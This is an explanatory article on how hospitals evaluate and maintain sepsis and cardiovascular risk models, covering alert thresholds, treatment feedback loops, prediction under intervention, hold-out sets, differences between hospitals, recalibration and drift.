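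If an alert sends a nurse to the bedside immediately, the hospital needs the prediction-level PPV. Its horizon should match the time in which an examination could find something, and it should count only the alerts that remain after silencing. Do and colleagues favour prediction-level evaluation for continuous monitoring, without matching lengths of stay, because clinicians watch patients until they leave. Tuttle and colleagues would report both levels, because prediction-level results depend on the chosen window and horizon and are harder to interpret clinically.

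The alert threshold should depend on who responds to the alert. After the 2021 Michigan study, Epic said that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending doctors and nurses (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). No threshold would justify treating patients on the score alone. At Mass General Brigham, the encounter-level PPV of version 2 never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached, so at least half of the patients treated would not have had sepsis.

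To decide whether to buy or keep the alert, a hospital needs to know how many patients the alert finds that staff would otherwise have missed. Of the 2,552 sepsis patients in the 2021 study, version 1 flagged 183 who had not received timely antibiotics. The researchers presented this 7% as a sign of how little the model added to ordinary care, while Epic described the same 183 as patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in all, or about 38 for each of those 183 patients.

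## When treatment changes the outcome being predicted

Hospitals install sepsis alerts so that staff can treat patients before sepsis develops. If the treatment works, the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, and the record shows an alert with no sepsis after it, just as it would for a false alarm. The record doesn't show what would have happened without the treatment.

### A correct model that appears to overpredict

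Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients and correctly estimates that each has a 30% risk of an event if untreated. Doctors treat 80% of them, and treatment halves the risk.

| | Patients | Risk | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 | 15% | 120 |
| Not treated | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| All flagged patients | 1,000 | 18% | 180 |

The model predicted 300 events and the record contains 180, so it appears to overestimate risk by two-thirds. The PPV is 18%, although 30% of these patients would have had the event without treatment.

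Treatment also lowers the model's measured ability to rank patients by risk. The full cohort includes another 9,000 patients, whom the model did not flag and who have a 3% risk and receive no treatment. If doctors had treated nobody, the flagged patients would have had 300 of the 570 events, and the flag alone would have had an AUROC of 0.73. With treatment, they have 180 of 450 events and the AUROC is 0.66. Sensitivity falls from 53% to 40% because treatment prevented events only in flagged patients.

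A model looks less accurate the better the treatment works and the more reliably staff respond to its predictions. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure doesn't become dangerously low, and the prediction seems to have been wrong. Clinicians may then stop trusting a model that was helping them. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If they usually do, a fall in accuracy may mean that the model is working, although it could still mean that the model is poor.

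Treatment can make a sepsis model look either less or more accurate than it is. Early antibiotics may prevent organ failure, so the case never appears in the record. But under Sepsis-3, a culture and antibiotics count as evidence of a suspected infection, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them helps meet the definition. A patient whose organs are failing for some other reason could then count as a correct alert. Both effects could have occurred at the four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model with live alerts, but version 2 could not have caused either at Mass General Brigham, where it ran silently.

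PREVENT has the same problem over a longer period. During up to eight years of follow-up at Duke, some patients probably started drugs for cholesterol or blood pressure, which would have prevented some heart attacks and strokes. PREVENT underestimated the observed risk there, so it probably underestimated the untreated risk by even more.

### Pessimistic predictions that come true

The error reverses when a prediction leads staff to do less. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss coma patients who die after doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support because of that prediction. Suppose 100 patients have a test result that doctors take to mean no recovery, and five of them would have woken up. If doctors withdraw support from all 100, all the patients die, and the test appears to have a PPV of 100%.

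*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome, as they did for those five patients, from predictions that change only how the outcome came about, as they did for the other 95. The two groups' records look the same, so doctors can't use them to learn how often the test is wrong.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model can harm patients and still look accurate. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because their outlook is better. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating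 the patients who benefited.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours and 1,000 have fast-growing tumours. In the slow-growing group, 600 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 400 survive six months with radiotherapy and 250 without it. The AUROC for predicting survival is 0.60 when everyone receives radiotherapy. If patients with fast-growing tumours stop receiving it, the AUROC rises to 0.68, but 150 more patients die within six months.

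The general argument uses a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. When the hospital starts to follow the model, care changes for only one of the two groups. The AUROC rises if this change widens the gap in outcomes between the groups and falls if it narrows it. Whether a rise or fall is good for patients depends on which group's care changed.

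| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUROC rises, the model was | If the AUROC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those at high risk | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a good outlook | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good outlook | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |

In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some policies were harmful even though treatment effects were not extreme, and some of these harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. The conditions for harm do not include the model's accuracy on historical data, so even excellent results in external validation do not guarantee that acting on the model is safe.

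Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. For example, if 30% of a group had the event before deployment and 30% still do afterwards, any change in that group's treatment did not affect the event rate. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This goes slightly too far, because a hospital might use the model to stop giving radiotherapy to patients who gain nothing from it. Survival and calibration would stay the same, but those patients would be spared the side effects.

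The theory also applies only in a narrow setting, because hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody, real models have many inputs, and the table holds only if the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the theory only for looking back at a model that a hospital deployed without a proper test. They suggest that a low AUROC, such as the one for version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan, might partly reflect successful treatment. An AUROC alone can't show whether it does, because a model that transfers poorly to a new hospital can also have a low AUROC.

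### Refitting a model on outcomes it has changed

Hospitals often respond to falling accuracy by refitting the model on recent patients. The refitted model would predict an 18% risk for patients like the 1,000 flagged in the example. If the hospital treats only patients above 20%, staff would stop treating them, and 300 in every 1,000 would have the event instead of 180. Refitting again on that year's records would bring the prediction back to 30% and restart the treatment, although the patients' underlying risk never changed.

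A pessimistic model doesn't correct itself this way. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model built on patients from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from such patients and they die, so a model refitted on data from the next five years gives them a 0% chance. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital has no data showing that these patients could now benefit.

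The best numerical evidence comes from a simulation. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked, then tested three situations:

- **Refitting:** After a single refit, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of specificity, with sensitivity fixed at 90%.
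- **A new model after an old one:** A model of death built after a kidney injury model had been in use lost 8% to 15% of specificity.
- **Two models at once:** When models of death and kidney injury ran together, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

If these losses are percentage points, even the smallest loss from refitting would mean 90 more false alarms per 1,000 patients who survive. The later model performs worse even though nobody has refitted it, because the earlier one has changed what happens to patients. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the hospital's account of the study, gives the example of a model that prevents sepsis and so prevents some of the deaths that a future model would be trained on. The third situation also matters for silent tests, since a silent model may run on patients whose care depends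 on another model's alerts.

These are simulated responses to simulated alerts, so the size of the effect in a working hospital could differ. It is hard to measure there because records seldom show whether a doctor acted on a score or would have done the same without it. Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected. But according to Balcarcel and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI does not require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow them might affect a model's performance.

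*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This would slow the feedback, but it would also make the sample unrepresentative, because the patients affected are mostly those with the worst predicted outcomes.

### Risk under a stated treatment policy

"Risk" can mean two things when treatment affects the outcome. Let Y be 1 if the patient has the event and 0 otherwise, and let X be the patient's recorded characteristics. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average of Y among patients with the same X under whatever mix of treatment they received. A model can instead estimate E[Y(a) | X], the risk for those patients if staff followed a stated treatment policy a, where Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under that policy. Researchers call this prediction under intervention.

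The 1,000 flagged patients have a different risk under each policy. Suppose doctors would have treated 40% of them without an alert.

| Policy | Risk |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 30% |
| Usual care without the alert | 24% |
| Care with the alert | 18% |
| Treat everybody | 15% |

A doctor discussing statins with a patient needs the risks with and without treatment. A hospital judging a sepsis alert cares more about the risk under usual care, because staff would notice and treat many of the patients without the alert. If 24% of patients would have the event under usual care and 18% have it once the alert is running, a model that predicts 24% is well calibrated for this purpose.

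Predicted risk can depend heavily on which treatment policy is assumed. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, studied 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The average predicted risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one.

Ordinary models can't produce these figures just by changing the treatment input. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, fitted cardiovascular models to the records of 4 million people in UK general practice. One of their examples is Jane, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model put her ten-year risk at 15.3% without blood pressure drugs and 17.7% with them. The predicted risk is higher with the drugs because doctors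 prescribe them to people at higher risk, not because the drugs cause heart attacks.

One solution is to fix the effect of the drugs at the value found in randomised trials. Jane's risk is then 17.3% without them and 12.8% with them. But suppose she starts the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The same model now gives 15.0% and 11.1%. It has counted the benefit twice, once for taking the drugs and again for the lower blood pressure they caused. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to use her blood pressure from before treatment, which gives 17.5% and 13.0% at both visits. This assumes that her blood pressure would not have changed without the drugs.

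### Testing a prediction about untreated patients

It's hard to check a prediction of untreated risk when doctors treated most of the patients. The patients they didn't treat are usually less ill, so checking the prediction only on them can mislead. Keogh and van Geloven correct for this with artificial censoring and inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose half of the 1,000 flagged patients have a high lactate level and a true untreated risk of 40%, and the other half have a normal level and a true untreated risk of 20%. The model does not use lactate and predicts an untreated risk of 30% for each patient, which is right on average. Doctors treat 90% of the patients with high lactate and 70% of those with normal lactate.

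| | Normal lactate | High lactate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Not treated | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Events among the untreated | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of staying untreated | 30% | 10% | |
| Weight for each untreated patient | 3.33 | 10 | |
| Weighted patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted events | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The method has four steps:

1. **State the policy.** Here it is "never treat".
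2. **Censor artificially.** Follow each patient only for as long as their care matches the policy. A patient whom doctors treat on arrival contributes nothing, and one whom they treat on the third day contributes two days without treatment.
3. **Estimate the chance of still matching the policy,** using everything recorded that influenced both treatment and outcome. If a patient had a 50% chance of staying untreated on the first day and an 80% chance on the second, the chance of both is 40%.
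4. **Weight each remaining patient by 1 divided by that chance,** as when reweighting a cohort that has lost more of some groups than others, and calculate calibration and the C-index with the weights.

Without weighting, 50 of the 200 untreated patients had events, or 25%, so the model would appear to overpredict. With weighting, the rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, which matches the prediction. The same calculation for the "always treat" policy gives 15%.

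In simulations, Keogh and van Geloven compared this weighted method with scoring only the patients who followed the policy. The simpler approach made a correct model of untreated risk look miscalibrated and overstated the model's ranking ability. The weighted method gave the right answers when its assumptions held. When Keogh and van Geloven broke an assumption, the weighted method was also biased, but less than the simpler approach in 58 of 64 comparisons.

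### How hospital practice breaks the assumptions

**Exchangeability** means that, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment had nothing to do with what would have happened to them. Doctors often break this condition by acting on unrecorded information. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives family preferences and informal judgements of frailty as examples. If lactate were missing from the record above, every untreated patient would get the same weight of 5, and the weighted rate would be 25%, no better than the unweighted rate.

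**Positivity** means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the care in question. Hospital protocols often remove that chance. Feng and colleagues give the example of a rule that every patient with creatinine above 3.0 gets dialysis. Under such a rule, weighting can't recover these patients' risk without dialysis, because none of them went without it.

Estimates also become unreliable when positivity is nearly violated. In the example, 200 untreated patients are weighted to represent 1,000, and because their weights are unequal, they provide about as much information as 150 equally weighted patients. If doctors treated 99% of patients with high lactate, only five would remain untreated, each counting as 100. One more event among those five would raise the estimated rate by ten percentage points. A sepsis protocol that gets nearly all such patients treated therefore leaves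 little data for estimating their risk without treatment.

**Consistency** means that the policy describes one well-defined kind of care, so the recorded outcome of a patient who received that care is the outcome the policy would produce. "Treated for sepsis" is not well defined if some patients got antibiotics after one hour and others after eight. The method also needs a correct model of who gets treated.

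Sperrin and colleagues show how serious these problems can be. For their main results, they tested their models against hypothetical outcomes constructed using the same drug effects they had built into the models. The final model's average gap between predicted and observed risk was only about 0.1 percentage points, but this test couldn't show whether the drug effects were right, so they also applied Keogh and van Geloven's method to their data.

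The model then appeared miscalibrated, in the same direction for men and women. But a few patients had extremely large weights, and the effective sample was a small fraction of the original. When Sperrin and colleagues used the same method to estimate treatment effects, the estimates were reversed. They conclude that their data supported neither positivity nor exchangeability. Few people kept to one treatment policy for the whole period, and many were already on treatment at the start, for reasons the records did not fully capture.

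The apparent miscalibration could therefore come from the model or from the test, and the data can't show which. A study of PREVENT's predictions of untreated risk would face the same difficulty, because it would need enough high-risk adults who went years without drugs, and information on why they went without them.

### Keeping the model's influence out of the data

A hospital that wants to know the risk under usual care can avoid much of this problem by collecting outcomes that the model has not influenced. It can do so in three ways.

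**Data from before deployment** are the easiest to get because the hospital already has them, but care changes over time. In *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions under which a model built before a new treatment arrived can be applied to later patients. The first is transportability: patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same risk under the old care in both periods. Their examples of violations include a change in smoking rates when the model does not include smoking, and a change in other treatments at the same time. They recommend comparing predictions with outcomes in related groups, such as later patients who still received the old treatment. A good match makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

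Testing in silent mode gives current data that reflect usual care, along with any other alerts already in use, but it can't show what happens once clinicians see the scores. *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions*, a 2018 protocol for a heart failure study, acknowledges this limitation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses readmission as an example of an outcome that a prediction can prevent, since a high score can prompt extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital. This feedback starts when silent mode ends and the alerts go live.

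A hospital can **withhold alerts from a few randomly chosen patients** for as long as the model is in use. The software scores everyone but hides the results for this hold-out set, and the hospital checks and refits the model on those patients only. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that most models will need something like this. They think statistical correction is often impractical because nobody can say exactly which actions resulted from a score.

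The ethical objection to a hold-out set is that doctors should use any information that could help a patient, and a hold-out set denies some patients this help for the benefit of others. Chislett and colleagues reply that refitting without a hold-out set also harms patients, because it makes the scores worse for everybody, and especially for high-risk patients whose risk the model now underestimates. Patients in the hold-out set can still receive every treatment, and their doctors still use their own judgement. However, Chislett and colleagues accept that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable, even with volunteers, if withholding a score could directly harm patients.

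Consent is harder to resolve. Asking each patient for permission respects their autonomy, but those who agree are unlikely to represent all patients, so a model refitted on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Choosing whole hospitals or areas at random lets each doctor treat all their patients the same way, but then care depends on where a patient lives, and the chosen places may not be typical. A simple random sample gives the best data but usually involves no individual consent.

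The objection to hiding an alert is weaker when nobody knows whether the alert helps, as with many sepsis alerts. If good trials had shown that an alert saves lives, hiding it from anyone would be hard to justify.

The size of the hold-out set matters too. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and testing whether outcomes differ between the groups. For event rates α₀ and α₁ in two groups, they estimate the minimum number of patients in each group as

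N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.841 is the usual 5% significance cut-off. The same formula applies to comparing patients with and without an alert. If the alert lowers the event rate from 24% to 18%, each group needs about 350 flagged patients. If it lowers the rate only from 19% to 18%, each group needs about 11,600. These are low estimates. At that size the expected difference only just reaches significance, so a study would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it takes about twice as many patients.

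Checking calibration also requires a large hold-out set. If the true risk is 24%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way with 50 flagged patients in the set, and about four with 500. A hospital that hides 5% of its alerts would need 10,000 flagged patients to get 500 in the hold-out set. A small hospital might therefore take years to find out whether its model is still calibrated, and usual care could change in that time.

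## Differences between hospitals and over time

Treatment and scoring rules can change a model's measured accuracy within one hospital. Accuracy also differs between hospitals, and independent teams have now tested both versions of the Epic Sepsis Model in enough places to show by how much.

### Version 1 and the gap at Michigan

Epic's documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis prediction model, based on three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on about 38,500 hospitalisations, 7% of them with sepsis, that found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 18% of patients, caught 33% of the sepsis cases and had a PPV of 12%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

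*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from University of Michigan IHPI, reports that the Michigan researchers attributed the model's lower accuracy to the outcome label. Epic had developed the model on cases billed as sepsis, and had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and removed alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over when sepsis starts and how to define it.

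Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. But version 1 has fixed weights, as Dutta and colleagues note, so the threshold is the main thing to tune. A different threshold would have changed the 33% and the 12% but not the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

Michigan's explanation fits the evidence better. When Kamran and colleagues excluded the late scores at the same hospital, version 1's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Choosing which scores to count can therefore change the AUROC by more than the disputed difference, although this doesn't prove that Epic's figure included late scores.

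### Nine hospitals with the same weights

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested version 1 on more than 800,000 visits to nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals, according to figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from Lyons's team. The weights were the same at every hospital, so the differences must come from the patients, the care or the records.

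University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more patients with cancer. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. This is the case-mix effect described earlier, on a larger scale.

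The link between sepsis rate and AUROC depends mostly on two hospitals, where about 12% of visits involved sepsis and the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. The correlation works out to −0.80 across all nine hospitals, but only −0.2 without those two. The other seven had sepsis rates between 4% and 8% and AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.72. A hospital with an ordinary sepsis rate can't use that rate to predict how well the model will work.

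### The meta-analysis and Epic's reply

Patel and colleagues pooled the independent tests of Epic's prediction models published up to August 2025. They found 22 studies covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients.

| Epic model | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
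| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care models, Epic's confidence interval lay entirely above the pooled one. The deterioration model did about as well as Epic had reported, so not all of Epic's models fell short.

The 11 results behind the sepsis figure come only from the nine networked hospitals and two studies at Michigan. Pooling required one figure from each study, which for Kamran and colleagues was the 0.62. Patel and colleagues measured heterogeneity, the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance, at 99.7% for the sepsis model. With tens of thousands of patients at each site, chance differences are tiny, so even modest real differences produce heterogeneity near 100%. The range of results is more informative, because none of the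 11 exceeded 0.72 and so none reached the bottom of Epic's range.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that the studies had mostly tested first-generation models, that its current sepsis model includes tools for local refitting, and that it already advises customers to validate locally. Epic is right about the sepsis results, which all concern version 1. But many organisations were still using that version in 2025, and Epic did not explain in its reply why its own figures for version 1 were so much higher.

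### Version 2 at four health systems

The independent study that Epic cited, by Wong and colleagues (February 2026), covers 227,091 visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis, at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. The results below are for the locally refitted model and count each visit once.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
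|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| With sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis beginning in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three sites, so this time its figures were a fair guide to performance elsewhere. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than OHSU, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

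Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop during a stay, which tend to be more complicated. The two systems with the lower AUROCs, Michigan and OHSU, supplied data only from large referral centres, where patients stay longer and fewer sepsis cases begin in the emergency department. Four sites are too few to separate these explanations. Sepsis rates alone don't explain the pattern, since OHSU had both more sepsis and a higher AUROC than Michigan. Accuracy across age, sex, race and ethnicity groups mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, and Wong and colleagues found no sign that any of these characteristics by itself made the model notably better or worse.

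On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, but the comparison can't show why because three things changed at once. Version 2 uses a different kind of model, each hospital had refitted it, and its training label was Sepsis-3, the same label used in the test, whereas version 1 was trained on billing codes. The reason doesn't matter to a hospital choosing between the two versions, but a hospital that plans to install version 2 without refitting it can't assume the same improvement. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on the untuned model. The only sizeable test of it so far was at Tufts, where the AUROC per patient was 0.86.

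### What a single national threshold would do

If a regulator or Epic told every hospital to send an alert at a score of 14, the model would catch at least 60% of counted cases at all four systems, but staff at Emory and MetroHealth would get far more alerts than needed to reach 60%. At 25, the score Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model would catch more than 60% at every system except Michigan, where it would catch fewer. At 37, it would catch fewer than 60% everywhere except Emory, and the shortfall would probably be greatest at Michigan.

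A national rule could instead fix the sensitivity and let each hospital find the score that achieves it. Clinicians would then answer about 160 false alerts per 1,000 visits at Michigan and about 40 at MetroHealth. Each hospital would also need its own labelled records to find that score, so the rule would still require the local validation that a national threshold was meant to replace.

The same score means different things at different hospitals for at least two reasons. Refitting gives each hospital a different model, so there is no reason to expect a 30 at Emory to match a 30 at Michigan. Hospitals also treat different patients. Patel and colleagues compare two tests of Epic's end-of-life index, in which a cut-off of 45 identified 23% of deaths among older adults living at home and 63% among patients with metastatic cancer. PREVENT avoids part of this problem because its output is a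 risk, so a treatment threshold of 7.5% has the same meaning wherever the equations are well calibrated.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Some models do perform well at new hospitals. Researchers at Duke University trained Sepsis Watch, a neural network that processes a patient's data as a sequence, on visits from October 2014 to December 2015, and Duke has used it in its hospitals since November 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, tested it on 205,005 visits to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The visits took place in 2020 and 2021, about five years after those in the training data, and the period included the covid-19 pandemic. Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives results for one threshold applied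 to all four departments.

| | Akron City | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 3.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Sensitivity at a score of 0.6 | 84% | 82% | 91% | 86% |
| PPV at a score of 0.6 | 20% | 19% | 13% | 18% |

A single threshold worked acceptably well across these four departments. But they belong to one health system and probably share much of their laboratory and recording practice, so they are an easier test than four unrelated systems would be.

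The setting also contributed to the high AUROCs. The study covered only the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department. Its definition of sepsis required signs of inflammation, a blood culture and organ damage, so it relied heavily on vital signs and laboratory results that the model also receives as inputs. Version 2 of the Epic model did best at Mass General Brigham under SEP-1, a similar definition. At Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, the Epic model had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.92. Sepsis Watch may therefore be no better than version 2, but it achieved its results in Ohio without local refitting, whereas version 2 was refitted locally. Duke researchers tested their own model with staff from the company Cohere Med, so an independent repeat would be useful.

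The score greatly overestimated the risk of sepsis if read as a probability. Even at a threshold of 0.9, only 17% to 26% of alerts were followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

### Which measures change when the data change

In *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025) built 475 logistic regression models to predict nine events, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis, within a year. Each model used one combination of database, method of choosing patients and definition of the event, drawn from seven databases of insurance claims and health records, three methods and three or four definitions per event. They then tested each model on the data from every other combination for the same event, more than 50 tests per model. Their main results use the 237 models built on at least 1,000 occurrences of the event.

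| What changed between building and testing | AUROC | Calibration and individual risks |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection only | Stable | Unstable |
| Event definition only | Stable | Unstable |
| Database | Unstable | Unstable |

AUROC stayed stable under a new event definition in the study by Reps and colleagues, but version 2 of the sepsis model went from 0.85 to 0.94 when the definition changed, probably because the sepsis definitions were further apart. Reps and colleagues compared variants such as any heart attack code with a heart attack code from a hospital stay, and their three patient groups were also alike, each a broad sample of adults. They warn that their finding may not hold for a very inaccurate definition. The three sepsis definitions differ on what the condition is.

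A score can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's opioid risk score at three health systems. The C-statistic was 0.815, but the score underestimated the risk of patients who went on to have the outcomes, and its sensitivity was very low.

### Recalibration

The simplest repair keeps the model and corrects its predicted risks. If p is the original risk and p′ the corrected one, then

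logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The hospital takes past patients with known outcomes and fits a logistic regression with logit(p) as the only input, which gives a and b. The intercept a moves all risks up or down. The slope b stretches or compresses them. If a = 0 and b = 1, the model needs no correction.

Suppose three patients have original risks of 2%, 10% and 40%. In hospital A, patients are sicker than the model accounts for, and their odds of the outcome are higher than predicted by the same factor at every level of risk, with a = 0.5 and b = 1. In hospital B, the predictions are too extreme, with a = −0.4 and b = 0.85.

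| Original risk | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 9.4% |
| 40% | 52.4% | 32.2% |

For the patient with a 10% risk in hospital B, logit(0.10) is −2.20. Multiplying by 0.85 and subtracting 0.4 gives −2.27, which corresponds to odds of 0.104 and a risk of 9.4%.

A calibration slope of 0.85 is realistic. *Association of early chloride-bicarbonate joint phenotypes with in-hospital mortality among intensive care unit patients with sepsis* tested a model of in-hospital death, developed in one intensive care database, on 23,824 stays from another and found a slope of 0.846. A slope below 1 commonly means that the model fitted some chance patterns in its original data, or that its predictors are more weakly related to the outcome in the new patients.

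Recalibration with a positive b keeps patients in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. It could not have fixed version 1 at the hospital where its AUROC was 0.54. It also applies the same correction to everyone with the same original risk, so it can't fix a model that predicts too high a risk for one group and too low a risk for another. That may be one reason it improved PREVENT's calibration only modestly at Duke. When the model's weights are wrong, the hospital has to refit them, which takes far more data than recalibration.

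If every hospital recalibrated the algorithm to convert its scores into local risks, a national rule could set the alert threshold at a risk, such as 10%, instead of a score. Hospitals would still differ in how many cases they caught at that threshold, but nurses everywhere would know that an alert meant a risk of at least 10%.

### Drift and how hospitals detect it

A model that was accurate when a hospital installed it can become inaccurate even if its weights stay the same. This is called drift. The hospital may start to see different kinds of patients, as in the covid-19 pandemic. Coding may change, as it did in the hospitals that Rhee and colleagues studied. A laboratory may replace a test. Doctors may order a test more often, which changes what a missing result means. Treatment can improve, and the model's own alerts can change what clinicians do.

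A hospital can check an algorithm without outcome data by tracking the average score, the share of missing values for each input and the number of alerts per day. A sudden jump often means that an input has stopped arriving or changed its units. Around the start of the covid-19 pandemic, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis alerts in this way in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. These checks are fast, but they don't show whether the predictions are still right.

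To detect when a model's predictions become too high or too low, a hospital has to compare them with observed events, which takes a long time when events are few. Suppose a recalibrated model predicts 25 sepsis cases a month at a hospital with 10,000 visits a year, and the true rate then rises by 20%, to 30 a month. Monthly counts vary by about 5 (the square root of 25) through chance alone, so a count of 30 would not be unusual. If the hospital adds up the monthly differences, the total after a year will be about 60 more cases than predicted, while chance would typically account for about 17. The hospital can therefore use a cumulative chart to detect within a year an increase that it would likely miss on a monthly chart. A hospital ten times the size would detect the same 20% rise within a month.

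The delay is much longer for PREVENT, because a ten-year risk takes ten years to check in full. Hospitals can compare events in the first year or two with the share of the risk expected in that period, but few patients have events so soon.

When observed events fall below predictions, the model may have drifted or the alerts may be preventing cases. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns that Duke's Sepsis Watch may prompt treatment in patients who never develop sepsis, and that any retraining has to allow for this. Wong and colleagues checked whether alerts were instead adding sepsis labels by prompting cultures and antibiotics. They found that sepsis rates after version 2 went live were in line with earlier years. This is reassuring but incomplete, because prevented cases and added labels could cancel out.

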